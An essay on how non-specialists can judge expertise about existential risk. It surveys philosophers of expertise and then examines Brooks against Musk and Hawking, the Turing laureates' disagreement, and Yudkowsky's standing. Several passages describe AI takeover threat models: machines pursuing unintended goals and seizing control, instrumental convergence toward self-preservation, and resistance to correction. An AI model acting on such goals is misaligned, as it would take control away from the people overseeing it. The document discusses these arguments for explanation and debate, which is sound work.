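# Who is well-informed about existential risk: researchers, advocates and funders

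## How a non-specialist can judge between experts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Scientists and others have suggested that advanced artificial intelligence, engineered bacteria and particle colliders might pose such a risk, but people who have studied each case disagree about how seriously to take it. An outsider may hear a scientist call the danger remote, a campaigner call it urgent, and a wealthy donor explain why they are paying for research on it. The outsider cannot check the science, so they have to decide whose opinion should change their mind, and by how much.

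Whether someone is a researcher, an advocate or a funder is a poor guide to what they know. A researcher produces findings about a technology or its dangers. An advocate argues in public for a view or a policy, whatever their training. A funder, which may be one rich person or a foundation, pays for the research or the advocacy. One person can combine these roles. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, attributed his departure from Google to his concerns about the harm its AI systems could do. A researcher who speaks out like that is also an advocate, as is a donor who gives speeches about the danger.

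### What "well-informed" can mean

Calling someone well-informed about an existential risk can mean at least three things. The person may know the facts of a field, such as how engineers train a language model or how an immune system recognises a bacterium. Someone with specialist knowledge of one such field is a domain expert. The person may instead know the arguments about the risk, including why anyone expects the technology to end in catastrophe, what critics have replied, and which replies remain unanswered. Or the person may judge probabilities well, which researchers can measure on questions whose answers eventually become known. A common measure, the Brier score, takes the probability someone gave to a claim, subtracts 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, squares the result, and averages over many claims. Lower scores are better, and a claim given a 90 per cent probability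 scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

A person can have one of these without the others. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), whose title uses the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe, found that the respondents least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. So knowing how to build AI and knowing the arguments about its dangers are separate accomplishments. (It does not follow that the arguments are good. People who already worry may be the ones who go and read them.)

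Wide reading also has limits. In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann imagines a man called Max who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. The friend immediately answers whatever Max asks, so Max acquires many true mathematical beliefs. He is still no mathematician, because he cannot work anything out for himself. An advocate or funder with good scientific advisers can be in a similar position. What they say may be accurate, but they depend on the adviser for that accuracy and are not reliable on questions the adviser has not answered.

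Under Grundmann's own, stricter definition, an expert has more evidence about a field than most people, reasons from it better, and is good enough at this by an absolute standard. He includes the absolute standard to exclude people like the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality, since nobody can read personality off the shape of a skull. By this definition, even the people best placed to estimate existential risk may not be good enough at estimating it to count as experts.

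Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, distinguishes in *Experts* (2001) between a field's primary questions, which its researchers mainly want to answer, and its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense has unusually extensive knowledge of both, where "knowledge" means true belief. An expert in the weak sense needs such knowledge only of the secondary questions. If two people read the same literature with equal care and come to opposite conclusions, the one who is largely wrong about the primary questions is an expert only in the weak sense.

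Whether some technology would cause extinction is a primary question, and an outsider can't look up the answer to see which well-read people got it right. An outsider can hope to check only the weak kind of expertise, which is whether a person correctly describes the evidence and the other side's case. Even that depends on where the person has been reading. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that critics of the idea have mostly written in blogs, opinion pieces and social media, and that academic work has paid much less attention to their criticism. A person who reads only journals will therefore know one side better than the other.

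### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman mainly considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or none they trust enough to use, and cannot become an expert before they have to decide. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that a layperson's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out which of two witnesses was at the scene and which has good eyesight. Similarly, a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may have reasons to think that one expert's grounds are better than the other's. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons.

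One source of evidence is the arguments the experts give. A novice usually cannot tell whether the technical premises are true, but can watch how the experts respond to each other. Suppose two builders disagree about the cause of a damp wall. The second rebuts every reason the first offers, and the first never manages to answer the second's points. Even an owner who knows nothing about damp has some reason to think the second builder knows more. Goldman calls the second builder's advantage dialectical superiority. He warns against confusing it with polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are.

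Agreement by other experts is another source of evidence, as when a patient gets a second and a third opinion before an operation, though the extra opinions add little if the later doctors just deferred to the first. The novice can also ask what third parties think of the expert. An electrician's licence, for example, shows that somebody competent has tested the electrician. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them vouch that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. How far a novice can rely on a credential therefore depends largely on how reliable the body that grants it is.

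A non-specialist can also consider experts' interests and biases. A mechanic who recommends an expensive repair will earn money from it, and a customer is right to bear that in mind. Goldman cited a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worried more about biases shared by a whole discipline, for instance when its members habitually oversell their results to attract funding. Outsiders will struggle to detect such a bias, because everyone they might ask shares it.

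Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best source of evidence. People can tell whether weather forecasts are usually right without understanding meteorology. Goldman's own example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only an astronomer could assess it, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up. Someone who keeps getting such claims right must have a method, especially when there are too many possible answers for guessing to work. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, the novice also has some reason to trust those experts' students and the colleagues they recommend. Goldman called his overall verdict "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

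### Can novices use the tests?

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right criteria but objects that applying them in any lasting dispute takes expertise the novice lacks.

A well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who has never learned to debate, so a smooth rebuttal shows little beyond rhetorical skill and familiarity with the subject. Grundmann describes a German television talk show in January 2019 that left its audience unable to tell which of two professors to believe. They disagreed about whether small breaches of the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, harm anyone. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler was quick-witted and appealed to common sense. He had argued that if such traces were toxic, smokers, who inhale vastly more, would be dead within months. The epidemiologist opposite him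 argued awkwardly, from numbers and countless studies, but he had the relevant research record and the overwhelming majority of specialists agreed with him.

The other tests have similar problems. Dissenters can dismiss a consensus as groupthink, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether its members are deferring sensibly to one another or just following the crowd. When a dispute persists, both sides have people with good credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Climate sceptics may have financial motives, but they reply that academic scientists depend on grants and prestige, and weighing these pressures against each other takes inside knowledge.

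Track record is also less useful for judging experts than it first seems. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work but may not know whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy points out that comparing mechanics on that would take a large sample of drivers, randomly assigned to garages. Sometimes even specialists cannot determine what effect a past event had. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, while other evidence indicates that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession, and researchers have not resolved the conflict.

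Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field settles another field's questions from their own reading of the evidence. Levy reasons that if trained scientists are unreliable when they do this, a novice who picks a winner between two scientists is at least as unreliable. On his account, people use the five tests only to extend trust they already have. A reader who trusts the major universities trusts the people those universities vouch for, and a climate sceptic does the same with the institutions he trusts. The sceptic's mistake is that he trusted the wrong institutions to begin with, and more diligent checking would not correct it.

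Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is far more optimistic. She holds that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can apply criteria of this kind, and she uses climate change as her worked example. The journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, describes her ranking of speakers, from laypeople at the bottom, through people with degrees in related fields, to active researchers and the leaders of the field. She tells laypeople to suspend judgment where the experts have reached no consensus. But climate change is a favourable example, because the consensus there is large and well documented. Her advice gives readers little help with a danger that specialists still dispute, and governments and donors have to make decisions before the specialists agree.

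Grundmann shares much of the pessimism. He gives debating skill almost no weight and thinks track records help only in sciences whose predictions a layperson can check. He proposes that laypeople first trust the people who work as scientists in the relevant field, unless there are signs that the field shuts out dissent or tolerates fraud. They should then follow what the great majority of those scientists agree on. In the nitrogen oxide case, this would have taken a few minutes with Wikipedia, which showed that Köhler directed a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides, whereas his opponent studied their toxic effects for a living.

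Grundmann acknowledges that this presupposes trust in science as an institution, so the two philosophers are closer than they look. The tests really help people who start with reasonable trust, but do very little for others. Levy concedes that a reminder to check credentials or funding is sometimes useful, but he would put most of the effort into institutions that make the signals of trustworthiness more accurate, much as trade associations came to vouch for merchants once buyers no longer knew them personally.

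*The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* (Douven and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses a simulation to partly answer where good starting trust could come from. Douven and Kriegeskorte took the probability judgments that 376 people had made about 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true, and gave each person's answers to one simulated agent. In every round, each agent picked a claim at random and drew another agent's name from its urn. The program then revealed whether the claim was true. If the other agent's probability had been closer, the first agent added a ticket with that agent's name to its urn; otherwise it added one with its own name. Over 1,000 rounds, the agents increasingly consulted the better judges. In a typical run, the correlation between how accurate an agent was and how often others consulted it reached about 0.81. When the agents pooled their tickets into a shared reputation,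 they found the good judges faster. They did this without using credentials or reasoning about anyone's record. Douven and Kriegeskorte present this as a description of how trust can arise, and leave open when it is justified. The process also depends on the truth being revealed in every round.

Levy's argument seems strongest against the idea that a novice can pick the winner of a serious dispute, and weaker against a more modest use of the tests. Goldman asked whether a novice can justifiably accept one expert's view outright, but also whether the novice can justifiably give one expert more credence than the other, and Levy grants that the criteria filter out some bad testimony. An advocate who cannot state the opposing argument, or a researcher who has concealed a payment, gives listeners a reason to discount what they say, and listeners don't need a degree to notice it. But Levy is surely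 right that people tend to have already settled the disputes that are easy to settle this way, so those that remain are mostly ones the easy checks did not resolve.

### Why existential risk is harder still

Questions about existential risk span several fields. Whether an engineered organism could cause a global catastrophe depends on its biology, how immune systems would respond, how it would spread through ecosystems, and what governments would do about it. Nobody is an expert in all of that, so anyone who offers an overall answer is trespassing on someone else's field. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that to be justified they also need a refined sense of how, and to whom, they should defer. A listener can at least check whether a computer scientist who predicts a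 political outcome has taken seriously what people who study politics think.

Because existential risk spans many fields, the other tests are less reliable too. In a debate, a speaker may leave a point unanswered because it comes from a discipline they never studied. A count of expert opinion depends on which experts are counted, and a doctorate in machine learning or immunology shows competence in only part of the question. Speakers with deep knowledge and no stake in the answer can be hard to find, because the people who know a technology best often build it for a living, and those who know the arguments best may be paid to study the danger.

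Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to check because it has never happened. People can check a predicted eclipse by looking up on the day. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival is what most of the forecasters expected anyway. A century without catastrophe would favour someone who had put the risk at 1% over someone who had put it at 10% by odds of only 0.99 to 0.90. A listener can still check a speaker's smaller claims, such as what a system will be able to do next year or whether an experiment will succeed, but someone could be right about all of these and wrong about whether the developments will lead to extinction.

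## Musk, Hawking and Rees against Rodney Brooks: must one build AI to judge its dangers?

Between 2014 and 2017, the most famous people warning that AI might destroy humanity had made their names in other fields. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014 that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". *Elon Musk Fears A.I.* (Leaf, 2017) also quotes him likening AI's builders to a man who summons a demon, sure he can control it. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC later that year that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, had helped found a centre in Cambridge to study existential risks, and he counted AI among them.

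The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought Musk, Hawking and Rees were wrong. He had directed MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Motherboard reported that he wrote a blog post telling the worriers to "chill". In a radio interview, WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016), he explained why Hawking and Musk had no reason to be afraid.

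The quarrel peaked in July 2017, when Musk asked a meeting of US state governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quotes him as saying that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Brooks replied two days later at an event at MIT. According to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, he said that the people giving such warnings had something in common: "they don't work in artificial intelligence themselves". He added that those who did knew how hard it was to get anything to work at the level of a product. He meant Hawking and Rees as well as Musk.

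Musk used the same kind of argument a week later. After the Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg called people who stoke fears of AI irresponsible, Musk described Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject as "limited", as Samuelson (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the objection can establish

Brooks made his point in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it seems to go like this:

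- Premise 1: The people who call AI an existential threat do not work in AI.
- Premise 2: People who work in AI know from experience how hard it is to make anything work reliably.
- Premise 3: People without that experience overestimate what AI will soon be able to do.
- Conclusion: Their warnings deserve little weight.

Premise 1 was too sweeping even then. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had shared a byline with Hawking on a 2014 newspaper article about the danger. Premise 2 is surely true, and premise 3 is plausible, although Brooks offered no evidence for it that week.

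The conclusion can mean that nobody should become more worried just because Hawking is worried, or it can mean that the danger is small. Only the first follows. Hawking's knowledge of black holes gave him no special insight into when machines might outthink people, so a reader who had deferred to him on that should return to whatever they thought before he spoke. To believe that the danger is small, they would need to trust Brooks or have some other evidence.

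The conclusion can also mean that these people gave bad arguments, but that does not follow. Hawking and Russell signed the same article, and the quality of its argument does not depend on which of them gives it.

Most versions of the argument go roughly as follows. People may one day build machines that outdo them at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how to ensure that such machines pursue what their makers intended, and machines that pursued something else could take control from people. Brooks's knowledge of how hard it is to build products bears mainly on whether and when people will build such machines. He told the writer Martin Ford that nobody had anything near as good as an insect, so he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon. This is a reason to expect a long wait, which would give people valuable time to prepare, but it is not a reason to think the machines would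 be safe once they exist. If anything, engineers who know how hard it is to make a robot behave in a warehouse should expect trouble making a much more capable system behave.

Still, a reader who can't check all of an argument's premises has to take some on trust. If Musk says that superhuman AI is ten years away, and his case depends on that date, the reader can reasonably treat the premise as unsupported until someone better placed to judge vouches for it. So a speaker's lack of expertise can weaken an argument for the reader, but only where the reader was relying on the speaker's word.

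The people best placed to vouch for the premises may be unrepresentative. In *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's Artificial Intelligence Divide* (Burch, 2017), the computer scientist Sameer Singh says that he and many other AI researchers are more positive than Musk because they would not work in the area if they expected it to bring doom. He meant this as reassurance, but if people who expect doom stay out of AI, the optimism of those inside it partly reflects who chose to join.

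### Five levels of knowledge

Brooks's objection distinguishes only between people who work in AI and people who don't. Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have described several levels of knowledge between total ignorance and doing the work. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, describes the levels in plain words.

The lowest level is beer-mat knowledge, the sort of fact that wins a pub quiz. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the book, uses chess to show how little one can do with it, since knowing how a bishop moves does not make someone a chess player. The next level is popular understanding, which people get from serious journalism and popular science books. They grasp what the ideas mean, and this serves them well where the science is settled. Where scientists still disagree, a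 popular book may not show readers which side specialists take seriously.

The next kind is primary source knowledge, which a person gains by reading research papers. Many outsiders who do this feel that they know the field. Collins and Evans think they are often mistaken, because papers leave out much of what researchers tell each other.

Someone who spends years talking with researchers can reach interactional expertise, a term Collins and Evans introduced in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Such a person can discuss the field as its practitioners do, and judge technical questions sensibly, without being able to do the work. The highest level is contributory expertise, the ability to do the work and add to it, which Brooks has in robotics.

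The controversial claim in *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) is that an individual can learn to understand a community's work from its conversation alone. Collins and Evans grant that the community needs people who do the work, or it would have nothing to talk about. They cite Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth yet spoke fluently about a world she could hardly act in. The boldest version of their claim is that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They did not really believe this when they began testing it in 2007. They asked blind people to pass as sighted in written conversation, looking for the point where the claim would fail, and were surprised not to find one.

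### Why reading the papers is not enough

A research paper rarely records whether other researchers believe it. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had founded the search for gravitational waves with detectors on Earth, published a paper linking his signals to bursts of gamma rays. The finding would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it was right. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) reports that Collins asked around the field and found nobody who had read Weber's paper. Physicists no longer bothered with his new claims because his earlier ones had lost their credibility around 1975, but an outsider could not have learned this from the paper itself.

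Ginsparg, who founded the preprint server arXiv, ran the paper through arXiv's screening software. Over a year, the software had correctly flagged 88% of the physics papers that human moderators later rejected, excluding those it could not process, but it did not flag Weber's. Even trained scientists make this mistake outside their own specialty. Reyes-Galindo and his colleagues once cited a 1978 paper from a leading acoustics journal for a definition, and a referee told them that the paper was part of a silly dispute they would do better not to revive.

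In 1999 the South African president Thabo Mbeki urged members of parliament to read the online literature about the dangers of the HIV drug AZT. They would have found alarming papers by once-eminent scientists, but specialists had stopped taking those papers seriously. Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that the resulting delay in treatment caused 10,000 deaths.

A reader of papers on AI risk faces the same difficulty, but the solution has a drawback here. Collins and colleagues say they are discussing which papers scientists find credible, not which are true. Someone who learns a field by talking to its members picks up their mistaken dismissals along with their good judgment about hopeless papers. If AI engineers in 2014 thought of existential risk as science fiction, an outsider who spent a year talking with them would probably have come to think so too.

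### The test with the physicists

Collins tested his own knowledge of gravitational-wave physics. He had studied the field's physicists since 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists, but he could not do the calculations or help build the equipment. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the test. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist in the field each answered. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins, and tried to say which. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

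By 2015 he was attending about one meeting a year, and he suspected that his knowledge had faded. He took a new test of eight questions, and this time asked other people to answer them as well. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, so that the highest possible total was 32. The scores, averaged within each group, were:

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists with no special knowledge |
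|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |

He still came close to the specialists. Perhaps the most striking result is that the astronomers and astrophysicists, who worked down the corridor from the specialists, did hardly better than social scientists. Markers without the relevant knowledge (right-hand column) found everybody's answers about equally good, and most people who heard Musk and Brooks argue in 2017 were in the same position.

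Collins also made an error in the second test. He thought he had answered a question about underground detectors correctly and that the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but researchers had since changed their minds about the main source of the disturbance, and he had missed the change. He minded more that he no longer knew many people in the field. Of 45 people who emailed about a newly detected signal over two days, he roughly knew only 20, so he could not tell how seriously to take the rest.

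These results are limited in what they show. The rules barred mathematical questions, on the ground that physicists often discuss their work without mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the Physics World reviewer that mathematics was central to his. The reviewer also thought that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test, because experience of doing physics is useful across fields. The markers compared the answers with what gravitational-wave physicists already accepted, and someone can learn a field's accepted answers thoroughly and still be bad at guessing what nobody in it knows yet. Forecasts about superhuman AI are guesses of that kind, and the test gives no reason to think that either the sociologist or the physicist would be good at them.

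### Where a well-read entrepreneur stands

An entrepreneur who has read popular books on AI risk and some newspaper coverage has popular understanding. If he also reads technical papers, he has primary source knowledge, with the dangers just described. Musk had at least popular understanding in 2014, since he publicly recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that summer.

By 2017 Musk may have had a higher level of expertise. He had helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI, and Tesla employed engineers working on self-driving software. Collins compares his own knowledge to that of managers of technical projects, who also have to judge work they could not do themselves. An entrepreneur who talks with engineers every week could reach interactional expertise the same way.

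How much an outsider learns from talking to experts depends on how frank and detailed the talk is, though. Collins once had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, about whether Barish understood the noise in his own detectors well enough to build the full-sized machines. Barish gave detailed technical reasons why Collins was wrong. Engineers may be less frank with the man who pays them. The knowledge also goes out of date, as Collins found, and machine learning changes much faster than gravitational-wave detection did.

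Talking with engineers also makes a person fluent only in what those engineers know. An entrepreneur can learn from his staff how a car detects a pedestrian without learning whether a much more capable system would resist correction. Brooks has a similar problem. If the astronomers in Collins's test are any guide, his long experience of building robots might be less help than one would expect in understanding large neural networks trained on text.

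Other critics doubt how useful the category is. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins weakens it by stretching it to put activists, journalists, critics and sociologists on the same level. A reviewer in *American Scientist* points out that interactional expertise may be worth acquiring, but that this does not tell a juror or a voter how to decide when experts contradict each other. Both complaints seem fair. Collins and Evans can help someone ask how an advocate got their knowledge and whom they still talk to. Those are better questions than whether the advocate has ever built an AI system, but they do not settle who is right.

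### Is Brooks a trespasser too?

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), attributes the mistakes experts make in another field to a lack of that field's evidence, of the skill to interpret it, or of both. His leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat serious diseases. Doctors tested this in studies and found no such effect.

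Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute. An astronomer can say this of astrology, but outsiders can easily be wrong when they call a field worthless. The second is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question, but then it is odd that the debate continues. The third, and most tempting, is that the trespasser's skills carry over. A physicist might think that anyone who can reason about black holes can reason about AI. Skills do sometimes carry over. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys who had learned how water bends light adapted faster than other boys when the experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target they were shooting at. But Ballantyne reads the wider research as showing that such transfer is difficult, and that people often wrongly believe they have managed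 it.

By this standard, Hawking and Rees were trespassing when they gave confident opinions about AI. They could have investigated the subject without trespassing, since Ballantyne doesn't object to people exploring a question outside their field if they don't claim to have settled it. They could also have kept to conditional claims, such as that certain dangers follow if engineers build machines cleverer than people, and left engineers to assess whether such machines will be built.

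However, the same standard also counts against AI engineers, because existential risk spans several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized. One of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs, which took palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers to work out. Engineers know what they can build, but they cannot infer from that how companies or governments will behave. At the MIT event in 2017, Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics said that "we will always be in charge of our technology". He could not have learned anything from building warehouse robots that would justify the word "always", so he was as far outside his field as Hawking was.

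Even if everyone is a trespasser, the charge can still have substance, because a listener can check whether a trespasser shows the deference that Levy and Varley require, which means taking other people's opinions and the shape of the existing debate very seriously. *Friend or Foe?* (2023) argues for a more charitable attitude to trespassers in general. Brooks can fairly complain if Musk ignores what engineers say about timing, as can Musk if Brooks has never engaged with the reasons people give for expecting a capable system to be hard to control.

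Ballantyne would say that everyone should be less confident. That helps Brooks less than it might seem, because he and his allies were confident too. Someone who trusts neither side's certainty would be unsure whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but would not dismiss the possibility.

### Three researchers with the same prize

Premise 1 has lost whatever force it had in 2017. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton now warns that AI could escape human control. In 2023 he said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio shares the worry and has turned his research towards safety, but LeCun has called such fears ridiculous.

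All three have contributory expertise in the technology, so LeCun can't tell Hinton and Bengio that they don't work in AI. Nor can they say that he has never met the arguments. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) places him at a private meeting in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, which the Future of Life Institute organised to discuss the existential risks of AI. (Many other AI researchers do turn out to be unfamiliar with basic ideas from AI safety.)

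LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio partly about engineering. He thinks that language models lack the grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous system would need, and that developing these abilities will take new methods. They also disagree about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. Hinton and Bengio fear that a capable system would seek control because control helps with almost any goal. LeCun replies that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce this desire. He expects engineers to build in safe objectives and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines.

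Nobody has yet built the kind of system in dispute, so AI researchers' experience of building its predecessors only partly qualifies them to judge its dangers. Their work is close to the questions about physical understanding and planning, but not to the question of what a more capable agent would want. A philosopher who has thought hard about that question may have as much to offer as they do.

A listener might count two against one, or look for other reasons to favour somebody. LeCun worked during the years of this argument for Facebook's parent company, Meta, which had invested heavily in AI. Hinton changed his mind late in life about the value of the work that had made him famous, which is some evidence that he is sincere. But this is little reason to favour him over LeCun, since nobody seriously doubts that LeCun is sincere too.

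### Brooks's dated predictions

Part of Brooks's objection was that people who build things know better how long they take. To his credit, he made this claim checkable. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the developments would happen no earlier than a given year, that some would happen by a given year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050.

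In his eighth annual update, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his list of predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. Readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He was right that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027; in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He had hoped that a robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house in a laboratory demonstration around 2025, but none had yet done so. His dates for SpaceX's large new rocket were later than Musk's, but they also proved too optimistic. Brooks has clearly been better than Musk at predicting how slowly machines come into use in the physical world.

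Brooks's marking of his own predictions deserves some caution. In mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* judged seven more of them ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open. Six said that something would happen no earlier than 2027 or 2028, and Brooks counted them as correct because it plainly would not happen sooner. The seventh, that tourists would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. A forecaster can get many "no earlier than" predictions right by choosing late dates for difficult things. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score to see how much skill his choices took.

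Brooks also judges for himself whether his predictions have come true. His 2018 list said that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their own pick-up and drop-off points, even in one part of a major US city, before 2032. Waymo has been running what looks like such a service for years. Brooks replies that Waymo's staff still step in remotely when a car gets stuck, so the company has not delivered the fully driverless service that everyone was promising in 2018. He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing". He has a point about the staff, but passengers do ride in cars with nobody at the wheel, and an independent judge might have marked the prediction wrong.

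His most successful prediction about AI is hard to weigh for a different reason. He predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key work. Large language models took off in 2023 and grew out of a 2017 paper. Brooks says he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. He had a good sense of how long ideas take to spread, but he did not foresee what this one would be able to do.

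That miss matters more for existential risk than the parcels and the taxis. Brooks had measured progress against insects, mice and dogs, and on that scale superhuman machines looked remote. Machines have since learned to write software and prove theorems, but they still can't carry a parcel up a stranger's front steps. He admits that he also failed to foresee how fast SpaceX would scale up its older Falcon 9 rocket, which had launched 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. His experience made him good at spotting promises that would come true late or never. It did little to help him foresee these two unusually fast developments, and people who worry about AI fear a development of that kind.

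Brooks now tells himself to make predictions only in fields where he knows something, a rule that might have helped everyone in 2017. Just before publishing his list of predictions, he nearly added that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but he left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies.

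## Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo: advocates without conventional credentials

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo are two of the best-known people warning that AI could end in human extinction, and neither has conventional credentials. Yudkowsky taught himself instead of attending high school or university, and Kokotajlo left a graduate programme in philosophy. Any authority they have comes from their later work. Yudkowsky's rests mainly on ideas that other people took up, and Kokotajlo's on a published forecast that proved more accurate than even he expected.

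### Yudkowsky's ideas and who took them up

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded an institute to build a superintelligence, a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. He soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous and changed the purpose of the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* summarises the case he made, mostly in blog posts between 2005 and 2008. He argued that an AI better than people at AI research would improve itself, and that each improvement would make it better at improving itself, until it surpassed all of humanity combined. This "intelligence explosion" would warp whatever values its makers gave it beyond recognition. Keeping people alive would be unlikely to be the most efficient way to serve the warped values, so by default everyone would die.

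Credentialed researchers took up some of Yudkowsky's ideas. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook described his proposal that designers should aim for a friendly AI from the start and allow for flaws in their own design. Nick Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's work at length in *Superintelligence*. A 2015 paper that Yudkowsky wrote with three colleagues introduced "corrigibility", now a common term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

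Other parts of Yudkowsky's thinking have fared worse. According to Collier, the intelligence explosion is probably the most disputed premise among people who worry about superintelligence, and most of them expect a more gradual process that leaves time to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Although he saw the risk from AI early, he, like most AI researchers at the time, long doubted that neural networks would amount to much, and he has admitted that this was a mistake.

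### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book-length version of the argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its publisher introduces Yudkowsky as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI pursue what people intend. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* calls him a philosopher and computer scientist. These labels describe what he works on, but a reader could easily mistake them for qualifications.

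Some reviewers set Yudkowsky's standing aside. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* holds that the only question that matters is whether the book is correct. That is right, but most readers still have to decide whom to trust, and reviewers gave them little consistent guidance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, notes that the physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade, while the New York Times likened it to Scientology. Marcus places the truth in between. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the argument as open.

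Yudkowsky's reputation also raised expectations. The hostile *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes from a reader who had looked forward to the book because Yudkowsky had founded the field and worked in it for over twenty years. The reader expected a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods would fail, but found the argument vague and completely abstract.

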